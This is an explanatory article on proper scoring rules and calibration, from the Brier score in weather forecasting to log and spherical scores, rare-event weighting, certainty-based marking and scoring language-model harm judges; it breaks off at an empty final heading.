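# Eliciting calibrated probabilities with proper scoring rules, from human forecasters to language-model judges

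## What a probability report is and how it can be checked

A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened, so that forecasters get their best grade, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Meteorologists use such rules to verify rain forecasts, economists use them to elicit people's beliefs, and machine-learning engineers use them to train models that output probabilities. More recently, developers and researchers have begun using large language models as judges, which read an answer or a message and return a verdict (correct or incorrect, harmful or harmless), often with a number attached. Most of the tools for checking whether that number can be treated as a probability come from earlier work on human forecasters.

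Much of that work began in weather forecasting. Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, traced odds and probabilities in weather forecasts back more than 200 years, but the practice of scoring them owes most to Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau. Brier worried that forecasters would "play the system", announcing whatever scored well instead of what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which removed the incentive to do so. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide, and Murphy and Winkler (1984), in *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, describe the sets of forecasts available for evaluation in meteorology as uniquely large. Psychologists took up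 Brier's score to study how well people judge their own knowledge. Forecasting tournaments, in which many people put probabilities on the same public questions, also use scoring rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The logarithmic score also underlies maximum likelihood, the most popular method for fitting probability models to data, which brought scoring rules into machine learning.

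### Reports, outcomes and base rates

A probability report, or simply a report, is the number a forecaster states, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The forecaster may be a person or a model, and the stated number may differ from what the forecaster believes. The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Settlement is when the outcome becomes fixed and the report can be scored. The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, the base rate of rain is 30%.

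If a forecaster reports a 70% chance of rain and the next day is dry, this does not show that the forecaster was wrong, because a 70% report implies a dry day three times in ten. Rain would not have shown that the forecaster was right either, since it is also compatible with a report of 60% or 95%. A single outcome can refute only a report of exactly 0% or exactly 100%, as Ebert (2007) notes in *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, a set of training slides for meteorologists.

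Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, hold that a probability expresses an internal state, a degree of belief, and that no correct value exists in the world to compare it with. On this view, the report cannot be checked against a true chance of rain on that day. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers defining the true chance as the frequency of rain on all days identical to this one in every relevant respect, but doubts that forecasters would ever agree on which days those were.

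Many reports can be checked together. If someone assigns 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, as in an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, something is clearly wrong with the reports. Far fewer reports can be enough. Ebert presents data from 2003 in which forecasters in Tampere, Finland, gave a 70% chance of rain on 34 days. It rained on 16 of them, or 47%. If 70% had been right for each day, the expected number of wet days would have been about 24, and the chance of 16 or fewer would have been around 0.4%. This calculation treats the days as independent, but wet days tend to cluster, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Ten days would have provided much less evidence, because even when 70% is exactly right, five or fewer wet days occur in about 15% of runs of ten.

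### Calibration and discrimination

The Tampere forecasts lacked calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the reported probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that rain follows about 30% of the 30% reports, about 70% of the 70% reports, and so on. Someone who rates a set of statements at 80% is overconfident if only 70% of them are true and underconfident if 95% are.

Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. Suppose Ada and Ben forecast rain in the same town for 200 days, and it rains on 60 of them. Ada reports the base rate, 30%, every morning. Ben studies the weather charts and sorts the days into two groups.

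| Forecaster | Report | Days | Wet days | Share wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Ben | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Ben | 10% | 150 | 15 | 10% |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben can help a builder decide when to pour concrete. Ben's reports have discrimination, meaning they separate days that turn out wet from those that turn out dry. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain, and Brier illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, made for a period in which it rained three times. On Brier's original scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the forecasts scored 0.19, while reporting 30% on all ten occasions would have scored 0.42.

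Discrimination can also exist without calibration. Suppose a third forecaster, Cleo, sorts the days exactly as Ben does but reports 60% for the wetter group and 40% for the drier one. Cleo's numbers are wrong, but anyone who has kept a record of them can learn to read 60% as 90% and 40% as 10%. Relabeling Ada's reports wouldn't separate the wetter days from the drier ones, because every report is the same number.

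The Tampere forecasters were closer to Cleo than to Ada. They discriminated well, given a base rate of 23%. It rained on 2 of the 101 days when they reported 0% or 10%, and on 35 of the 48 days when they reported 80% or more. But their reports were too high at every level from 10% upwards. It rained on 36% of the days when they reported 50%, and 2 of the 13 days when they reported 100% stayed dry.

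Lichtenstein and colleagues found that eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City tended to overstate the chance of rain in 1,095 forecasts made in 1951. They suggested that the forecasters were hedging, because the public forgives a forecast of rain on a dry day more readily than a failure to warn of rain. If so, the forecasters may have reported higher probabilities than they believed. A calibration check cannot distinguish this from an honest mistake because it compares only reports and outcomes.

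Weather forecasters have been better calibrated than most people tested. In Weather Bureau records from 1967 and 1968, their rain forecasts for the period immediately ahead differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points, whereas people in laboratory experiments were generally poorly calibrated and usually overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought years of daily practice with probabilities might explain the difference, although they had little research on training to draw from.

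How well calibrated someone looks also depends on the mix of questions. In a 1960 experiment, five listeners tried to identify words through noise and rated their confidence in each answer. They looked well calibrated on average across all the words, but they tended to be overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the easy ones, and the two errors cancelled.

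### Confidence in a verdict and the probability of harm

A model that screens messages might return "harmless, 90% sure". The 90% is confidence, meaning the probability that the verdict is correct, so the probability that the message is harmful is 10%. When there are only two possible verdicts, the probability of harm equals the confidence after a verdict of "harmful" and one minus the confidence after a verdict of "harmless". If a moderator ranks messages by confidence without converting it to the probability of harm, the messages most confidently judged harmless will appear at the top of the list, next to those most confidently judged harmful.

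Psychologists have long had separate names for the two ways of asking. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In the "half-range" method, people choose an answer and state the probability that it is correct, which should never be below 50%. In the "full-range" method, they state the probability that one answer, fixed in advance, is correct, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Choosing "liqueur" with 80% confidence expresses the same belief as giving "precious stone" a probability of 20%.

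The distinction also matters for calibration. Suppose a model screens 1,000 messages, calls 900 of them harmless and 100 harmful, and attaches 90% confidence to every verdict. Suppose also that 840 of the "harmless" verdicts and 60 of the "harmful" ones are correct. The model is right 900 times out of 1,000, so its confidence looks perfectly calibrated overall. Its calibration looks much worse when the same output is converted into probabilities of harm. Of the messages with a 90% probability of harm, only 60% are harmful, so blocking them all would block 40 harmless messages, whereas the reports implied 10. Of the messages with a 10% probability, a little under 7% are harmful. The errors on the two sides offset each other in the pooled figure, as the hard and easy words did for the listeners.

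The conversion works only when the model has two possible answers. If it may also answer "unclear", the remaining 10% has to cover two alternatives, and the output doesn't show how to divide it between them. Neither number measures severity, so the report is the same for a 10% chance of a mild insult and a 10% chance of a poisoning.

### What settles the question

All of these checks need outcomes, and how to get them depends on the question. Some outcomes can be observed directly, as when a rain gauge shows whether it rained. Even then, the definition of the event needs care. Lichtenstein and colleagues recount that researchers checking a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, could not tell whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace of precipitation (less than a hundredth of an inch) as rain. The researchers therefore ran the analysis both ways. The six-hour forecasts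 were too high if traces did not count and very well calibrated if they did. The twelve-hour forecasts were well calibrated if traces did not count and too low if they did. Observations can also contain errors. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, says that verifiers mostly ignore these errors, which is tolerable as long as they are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts.

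Other questions cannot be settled by a measurement, so people settle them by applying a label. For example, trained raters decide whether a message is harmful under a content policy, and their decision becomes the outcome. A report of 70% is then a forecast of what the raters will decide, and it needs a rule for turning their decisions into a single outcome. If 70% of all available raters would call a message harmful, the probability that one randomly chosen rater does so is 70%, but the probability that a majority of five randomly chosen raters does so is about 84%. A model that forecasts under one of these rules and is scored under the other will look miscalibrated, even if its forecasts are correct for the rule it used.

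Labels can also be wrong. In a 1962 study by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, also covered in the 1976 review, judges read personality-test profiles of men in a veterans' hospital and decided whether each man had been admitted for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. Undergraduates were right 70% of the time at first, with an average confidence of 78%. The study counted the hospital's own classification as the correct answer, even if the hospital was wrong. Harm labels have the same limitation. If the raters and the model both overlook some type of harm, the model's reports can be perfectly calibrated to the labels and still badly understate the harm.

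Finally, some questions have no observable outcome. One example is whether a particular answer about chemicals will help someone injure another person. In most cases nobody will find out, because what the person who asked does after the conversation is out of sight. Asking raters whether the answer looks dangerous produces an outcome that can be scored, but it changes the question. The probability that raters would call an answer dangerous may be high even when the probability that it leads to an injury is tiny.

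Scoring reports and measuring their calibration both require outcomes. Without outcomes, one can still test whether a set of reports is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability. For example, the chance that an answer contributes to a poisoning cannot exceed the chance that it contributes to an injury of any kind. Such tests are worth doing, but coherent reports can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

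The other option is to rely on the forecaster's record on questions that did settle. Some evidence suggests that calibration carries over from one task to another. Lichtenstein and colleagues report an experiment from around 1960 in which eight people received feedback on their calibration over four days while they estimated the share of blue dots in an array, judged whether general statements were true and lifted weights blindfolded. On the fifth day, they were better calibrated on a new task with pairs of words than eight people who had received no feedback. But all of those tasks had answers that the experimenters could look up, and the listening experiment suggests that calibration shifts with difficulty even within a single task. No experiment of this type can directly test whether a good record extends to questions without answers.

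## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

If a question's outcome becomes known, a scoring rule assigns a score to each reported probability. For a yes/no question, the rule amounts to two lists, one giving the score for every possible report if the event occurs and the other giving the score if it does not. Forecasters know both lists when they choose a report, but not which one will apply.

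A forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports probability p. The expected score of the report is the average of its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't, weighted by q and 1 − q. A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief q, no report has a better expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Paying everyone ten dollars whatever they report is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same amount. The definition assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, which is not true of people who dislike risk.

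In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the general idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition, in 1956.

### Why absolute error fails

A natural way to grade a report is by its distance from the outcome, so that a report of 0.7 has an error of 0.3 if the event occurs and 0.7 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is 0.7. The expected error of a report p is

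0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

The expected error falls as p rises to 1. The honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. A forecaster who believed 0.51 would also do best to report 1. As the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out, absolute error makes 1 the best report for any belief above one half and 0 the best for any belief below it.

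Zhang and Ding's *Scoring Rules* introduces the subject to students with a rule that has the same flaw. A forecaster who reports probability p of snow gets p points if it snows and 1 − p points if it doesn't, so someone who thinks snow has a 60% chance should report 100%. Frongillo and Waggoner's *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* explains why. Minimising absolute error leads a forecaster to report the median outcome, and when an outcome is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the median is 1. Minimising squared error leads the forecaster to report the mean, which for a 0-or-1 outcome is the probability of a 1.

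### Why the Brier and log scores work

The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event occurs and p² if it does not. A forecaster with belief q therefore expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Multiplying this out gives q − 2pq + p², which can be rearranged as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term depends only on the belief, so the report cannot change it. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and misreporting raises the expected penalty by exactly (p − q)².

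The log score is ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Subtracting this from the expected score of the honest report gives the cost of misreporting:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an information-theoretic measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is never negative because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this inequality to each logarithm in the negative of the divergence, q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), shows that the sum is at most (p − q) + (q − p), which is zero. Equality requires p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

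The table gives the expected scores for a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability. Lower is better in the first two score columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −∞ |

Zhang and Ding also show how to derive both rules without guessing. Suppose the score is f(p) if the event occurs and f(1 − p) if it does not. For the expected score to peak at p = q, its slope there must be zero, so q f′(q) = (1 − q) f′(1 − q). Setting f′(x) = 1/x makes both sides equal to 1 and gives the log score. Setting f′(x) = 1 − x makes both sides equal to q(1 − q) and gives a rescaled Brier score.

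The same formulas apply if q is the frequency with which the event occurs rather than a belief. In the long run, someone who reports that frequency will score better than someone who reports anything else. A proper score can therefore serve both as an incentive for honesty and as a measure of accuracy. In the earlier rain example, Ada, who always reported the base rate, has an average Brier score of 0.21, and Ben has 0.09. Cleo, who separated the days as well as Ben but reported the wrong probabilities, has 0.18.

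### The tangent-line picture

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a single drawing can generate all those for yes/no questions. Higher scores are better here, so the Brier score takes a minus sign. The drawing has probabilities from 0 to 1 along the horizontal axis and a convex curve G over them, which sags in the middle like a hanging chain. When a forecaster reports p, the score comes from the tangent to the curve at p. If the event occurs, the score is the tangent's height at probability 1, which is G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p), where G′ is the slope of the curve. If the event does not occur, the score is the tangent's height at probability 0, which is G(p) − pG′(p).

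With belief q, the expected score is the average of the tangent's heights at the two edges, with weights q and 1 − q. Because the tangent is a straight line, that average is its height at q. A convex curve never dips below any of its tangents, so no tangent is higher at q than the curve, and the tangent drawn at q touches the curve there. The best report is therefore p = q. If the curve bends everywhere, every other tangent is lower at q, and the rule is strictly proper. If part of the curve is straight, all reports along that part share one tangent and earn the same scores.

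For the Brier score, the curve is G(p) = p² − p, which has a height of −0.21 at a belief of 0.7. The tangent for a report of 0.9 runs from −0.81 at the left edge to −0.01 at the right, which are the two possible scores for that report. At 0.7, the tangent's height is −0.25. The gap of 0.04 between the curve and the tangent is the expected score lost by misreporting, and it equals (0.9 − 0.7)².

Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex curve, apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores. Any scoring rule gives each report two scores, one for each outcome, and these define a straight line whose height at q is the expected score for a forecaster with belief q. That forecaster wants the line that is highest at q. The upper boundary of a collection of straight lines is convex, and if the rule is proper, the line for each report p must touch that boundary at p. McCarthy stated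 the result for a finite number of outcomes, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature.

The height of the curve at q is the best expected score for someone whose belief is q. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses this to explain that the curve has to be convex because forecasters should always expect to benefit from learning more. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If studying a weather chart would move that probability to either 0.9 or 0.1, the expected score would improve to 0.09.

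### Every proper rule as a mix of decisions

People often want probabilities to help them decide whether to act. Suppose a builder has to decide whether to postpone pouring concrete because it might rain. Postponing wastes the day if it stays dry, and pouring ruins the concrete if it rains. If we scale these two costs to add up to 1 and call the cost of postponing needlessly t, then ruining the concrete costs 1 − t. If the probability of rain is q, postponing has an expected cost of t(1 − q) and pouring has an expected cost of (1 − t)q. Postponing is cheaper exactly when q is greater than t, so t is also the probability of rain above which the builder should postpone. If ruined concrete costs nine times as much as a lost day, t is 0.1.

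Suppose the builder relies on a forecaster's report, and the forecaster's penalty equals the builder's loss. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, because the forecaster has no reason to push the builder into a worse decision. It is not strictly proper, because different reports can lead to the same decision and therefore the same penalty, as reports of 30% and 80% do for a builder with a threshold of 10%.

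Many people who face different losses may use the same forecast. We can define the forecaster's penalty as the sum of their losses, with weight w(t) on each threshold t. Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that, again under technical conditions, the proper scoring rules for yes/no questions are exactly the rules of this form. Such a rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight.

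The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold. If it rains, users with thresholds above the report p did not act, and each loses 1 − t. Adding up 2(1 − t) from t = p to t = 1 gives (1 − p)². If it stays dry, users with thresholds below p acted, and each loses t. Adding up 2t from t = 0 to t = p gives p². A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) instead gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), which is the log score with its sign reversed. In the earlier drawing, the weight w(t) measures how sharply the curve bends at t.

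This also explains the harm done by misreporting. If a forecaster believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, a user with a threshold of 0.2 acts either way, and a user with a threshold of 0.95 does nothing either way. Only users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 make a worse decision than they would have with the honest report. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) numerically checked the relationship between decision losses and scores for several ways of combining forecasts in a simulated betting game. For simple averaging in one of the simulated settings, the extra loss from decisions, added up across all thresholds using the log score's weights, was 0.0891 bits per round, the same as the shortfall in the log score.

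The philosopher Levinstein uses Schervish's result to explain, in practical terms, what makes a degree of belief inaccurate. People who do not know which decisions they will face can average their expected losses over the possible decisions, and that average is a proper scoring rule. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand independently arrived at proper scoring rules by averaging cost-weighted errors in the same way.

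Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which thresholds matter. Counting how often a model is right when any report above 50% is treated as a "yes" puts all the weight on one threshold, so reports of 51% and 99% score the same. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most relied on a fixed threshold or on the top few items in a ranking. For use when the relevant costs are roughly known, they offer a clipped Brier score, which counts only the thresholds within a chosen range. For a given outcome, two reports that are both above the range or both below it get the same clipped score.

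### Brier, log and spherical scores

A third classic rule, the spherical score, comes from psychology. It divides the probability assigned to the actual outcome by the square root of p² + (1 − p)², where p is the reported probability of the event. Higher scores are better, and a report of 0.7 earns 0.92 if the event occurs and 0.39 if it does not. The three rules weight extreme thresholds very differently. The table shows each rule's weight at each threshold as a multiple of its weight at 50%.

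| Threshold | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 250 | 0.35 |

MacKay suggests that the spherical score might suit finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased.

The Brier and log scores can also rank forecasters differently when a question has three or more possible outcomes. MacKay imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If Brazil wins, the second forecaster gave the actual result a higher probability but gets a slightly worse Brier score, 0.20 against 0.19 on MacKay's scale, because the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability was divided. The log score uses only the probability given to the actual result, a property known as locality,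 so it ranks the second forecaster higher.

When there are more than two outcomes, the log score and its rescaled versions are the only proper rules that are local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for scores that vary smoothly with the report, and McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, showed that the smoothness condition is unnecessary. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, argues that local rules are easier to explain and that students would find it unfair to score below someone who gave the right answer a lower probability. Atmospheric scientists have objected that near misses should earn some credit. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecast centred on 20 was more useful than one centred on 5,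 even if both gave 21 degrees the same probability. This dispute doesn't arise for yes/no questions, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

The log score can also be interpreted as evidence. If one forecaster's total is 3 nats higher than another's, the first forecaster's probabilities made the observed outcomes about 20 times as likely as the second's did, provided that each report took earlier outcomes into account. Someone choosing between the two can use that ratio to update their confidence in each. The Brier score has no such interpretation, but it is symmetric. Reporting 0.3 while believing 0.2 worsens the expected score by as much as reporting 0.2 while believing 0.3. Savage showed that, for yes/no questions, only the squared-error rule has this property.

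All three rules rank reports on a single yes/no question in the same order, but their averages over many questions can rank forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. How often the choice of rule changes who ranks higher is an empirical question. Bickel examined five years of exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each question. Ranking the students by total log score or by total rescaled Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.991.

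Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found much less agreement between the Brier and log rankings of ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.15. One forecaster, who tended to give extreme probabilities, ranked third on the Brier score and last on the log score. Ten people are too few to show how large the disagreement usually is. The contrast with the Stanford students may be partly because those students knew that the log rule would determine their marks, which gave them a strong reason to avoid reports near zero.

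### Very small probabilities

The rules differ most on rare events. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.001. The table shows the expected penalty for reporting a different probability.

| Report | Brier cost | Log cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009801 | 0.0997 |
| 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.001. Under the Brier score, reporting 1% instead of 0.001 raises the expected penalty 81 times as much as reporting zero does. If the forecaster is fined $100 for every point of Brier score, reporting zero raises the expected fine by only a hundredth of a cent. Under the log score, reporting zero makes the expected penalty infinite, because the event has a one in a thousand chance of occurring and the score is minus infinity if it does. On a form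 that accepts only whole percentages, the forecaster should therefore write 0 under the Brier score and 1 under the log score.

The table shows that the log score can penalize overestimates more than underestimates. When the true probability is one in a thousand, a report ten times too high incurs nearly five times the expected penalty of one ten times too low, and the ratio is even larger for hundredfold errors. Each further tenfold cut in the report adds only about 0.0023 nats to the expected penalty. The log score strongly discourages reports of exactly zero, but it gives only a mild incentive to distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a million.

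### Which rule suits rare, severe events

Supporters of the log score regard its infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an outcome that occurs as fair. MacKay compares the forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and goes bankrupt. The economist Reinhard Selten considered the penalty a defect, since a single mistaken zero ruins a forecaster's average and no number of excellent forecasts can repair it. This matters in practice because a zero may come from rounding, and the recorded outcome may be a labelling error.

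A common fix is to put a floor under the score, but this can remove the incentive to report honestly. *AlphaBet* (2026), which covers scoring rules as rewards for training language models to forecast events, considers a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when the event occurs. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is 0.0005. An honest report earns ln 0.001 if the event occurs and slightly less than zero if it does not. A report of zero is always at least as good, because it earns the same ln 0.001 if the event occurs and exactly zero if it does not. With this floor, reporting zero is the best policy for any belief below about 0.0027. One way to avoid the problem is to raise any report below 0.001 to 0.001 before calculating the score for either outcome. Honest reporting is then always an optimal policy, although all reports below the floor receive the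 same scores. Another option is to use the Brier score, which needs no floor.

Making misses count for more can also reward exaggerated forecasts. If an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by 100 whenever the harmful event occurs, the best report for someone with belief q is 100q/(100q + 1 − q), which turns a belief of 0.1% into a report of 9.1%. Scoring only the cases in which a disaster happened is an extreme version of the same mistake, because the best policy is then to predict disaster every time. *Forecaster’s Dilemma* (2015) names this problem and recommends proper weighted scores instead. Weights can depend on the threshold, or on how severe an event would be if the severity weight is set before the forecasts are made, but not on whether the event happened.

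The relative severity of misses and false alarms determines the probability threshold for acting. If missing a harmful event is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%. The Brier score gives only 1% of its weight to thresholds below 1%, so it is a poor guide to which forecaster would be more useful for that decision. The log score gives these thresholds far more weight, but it gives equally large weights to thresholds near 100%, which may be irrelevant.

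Several researchers have therefore proposed rules that treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 differently. MacKay describes one in which a forecaster who reports probability p of an earthquake scores 1 − p, plus a penalty of ln p if an earthquake strikes. Raising the report from one in a million to one in ten lowers the 1 − p term by nearly 0.1 but reduces the size of the penalty from 13.8 to 2.3. The rule is strictly proper, and its weight at threshold t is 1/t, which is largest at low thresholds.

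Merkle and Steyvers tested how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. Under the Brier score, the average forecast of a crowd beat 519 of its 624 members. Under a strictly proper rule that emphasised low-probability forecasts, it beat only 333. They attribute the drop to a trade-off in which the average forecast successfully predicted that nothing would change but made some bad forecasts when something did. They also warn that the second rule gives almost the same score to all reports from about 70% to 100%. They advise starting from how bad false alarms are relative to misses. When the corresponding threshold lay between 20% and 80%, further details of the rule made little difference, but they mattered a good deal at more extreme thresholds.

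Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a rule for probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. They wanted to compare methods for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular token. Some methods return an estimate of exactly zero, which makes a standard measure of relative error, the Itakura-Saito loss, infinite. Their rule has the weight (t + ε)^(−α), where the small number ε keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero and α controls how fast the weight grows as t approaches zero. Underestimating by a given factor brings a larger penalty than overestimating by the same factor when α is above about 1.5, and a smaller one when α is below that. Near zero, the log score behaves like a rule with α = 1, which is why overestimates received larger penalties in the one-in-a-thousand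 example.

The results of Parulekar and Liu's comparison depended on the penalties they chose. Their own method generally did better when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were roughly equal. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, and they suggest that it may suit audits of catastrophic risk for that reason. The true probability is still the best possible estimate under every setting of α, so their rule does not reward exaggeration. Changing α affects only which of two wrong estimates counts as worse.

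Evaluators of real forecasts usually have only outcomes, not known probabilities to score each estimate against, and no choice of weights makes up for having too few outcomes. If an event has a true probability of one in 100,000, and one forecaster reports that while another reports one in 10,000, it takes about 45,000 settled cases, on average, before the log scores favour the correct forecaster by odds of 20 to 1.

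## Scoring confidence given in steps or in words

The rules described so far score a number, but people often state their confidence as a step on a scale (low, medium or high, or 1 to 5) or as a word such as "likely". A scoring rule can still reward honesty if every step or word has a score and the person knows the scores in advance.

### Certainty-based marking

The clearest example is certainty-based marking, which the physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced in medical education at University College London (UCL) in 1994. The online learning platform Moodle now offers it too. As Gardner-Medwin explains in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, students give a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3 with each answer. A right answer earns marks equal to the confidence level, and a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6 respectively. If a student believes an answer has probability q of being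 right, the expected marks are as follows.

| Level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | q | below 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4q − 2 | 2/3 to 4/5 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9q − 6 | above 4/5 |

The switching points are where neighbouring levels have equal expected marks. Levels 1 and 2 tie when q = 4q − 2, which gives q = 2/3, and levels 2 and 3 tie when 4q − 2 = 9q − 6, which gives q = 4/5. A student who is 75% sure expects 1 mark at level 2 and 0.75 at either of the other levels.

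This is a proper scoring rule of the threshold type described in the previous section, with a weight of 3 on the threshold 2/3, a weight of 5 on 4/5 and zero weight on all other thresholds. At the first threshold, a student who stays below loses 1 mark if the answer is right, and one who goes above loses 2 if it is wrong. At the second, the corresponding losses are 1 and 4. Subtracting these losses from 3 marks for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives every mark in the scheme.

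The rule is not strictly proper. A student who is 81% sure and one who is 99% sure should both choose level 3, and they get the same marks for the same outcome. The scheme gives students a reason to pick the level that matches their confidence, but it doesn't elicit a more precise probability.

In an early trial, students revising for exams used the scheme on a bank of 376 true/false questions. They were right on 56% of their level 1 answers, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, each within the range where that level scores best. But the range for level 3 runs from 80% to 100%, so some of the level 3 answers probably belonged at a lower level. In 4 of the 107 sessions, students' accuracy at level 3 was far below 80%.

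The marks were also useful for grading. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* compares them with plain percentages correct in six exams, each taken by about 350 students. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a test's questions rank students, was 0.925 for the confidence-based marks and 0.873 for the percentages.

### Designing a scale

A designer can build such a scale for other thresholds. If moving up one step adds *a* marks when the answer is right and subtracts *b* marks when it is wrong, the move raises the expected score when *q* is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). The designer puts a threshold at *t* by setting the ratio of *b* to *a* at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 2 to 1 for a threshold of 2/3 and 4 to 1 for 4/5. For questions with more than two possible answers, where students may be less than 50% sure of their best guess, Gardner-Medwin tried wrong-answer marks of 0, −1 and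 −4, which lower the thresholds to 1/2 and 3/4.

The thresholds have to rise from one level to the next, or some levels will never be worth choosing. Gardner-Medwin criticises a scheme used elsewhere that gave 1, 2 or 3 marks for right answers and −1, −2 or −3 for wrong ones. Moving up a level adds one mark if the answer is right and subtracts one if it is wrong, so both thresholds are at 50%. Anyone more than 50% sure should choose level 3, and anyone less sure should leave the question blank. Students who followed their teachers' advice and chose level 1 when unsure would have scored worse than bolder classmates with the same knowledge.

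More steps record confidence in more detail but are harder to remember. A scheme that Hassmén and Hunt used in 1994 has five levels, with 20, 54, 74, 94 or 100 marks for a right answer and 10, −8, −32, −64 or −120 for a wrong one. It is proper, and the thresholds between levels are at about 35%, 55%, 62% and 90% confidence, but few students could work these out during an exam.

The same method works for rating how likely an event is. Suppose a platform wants reviewers to rate each message's risk of being harmful as low, medium or high, with thresholds at 1% and 10%. "Low" could earn 0 points whether or not the message turns out to be harmful. "Medium" could earn 99 points if the message is harmful and −1 if it is not, and "high" could earn 108 and −2. A reviewer who gives a message a 5% chance of being harmful then expects 0 points for "low", 4 for "medium" and 3.5 for "high".

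### Steps without a probability or a payoff

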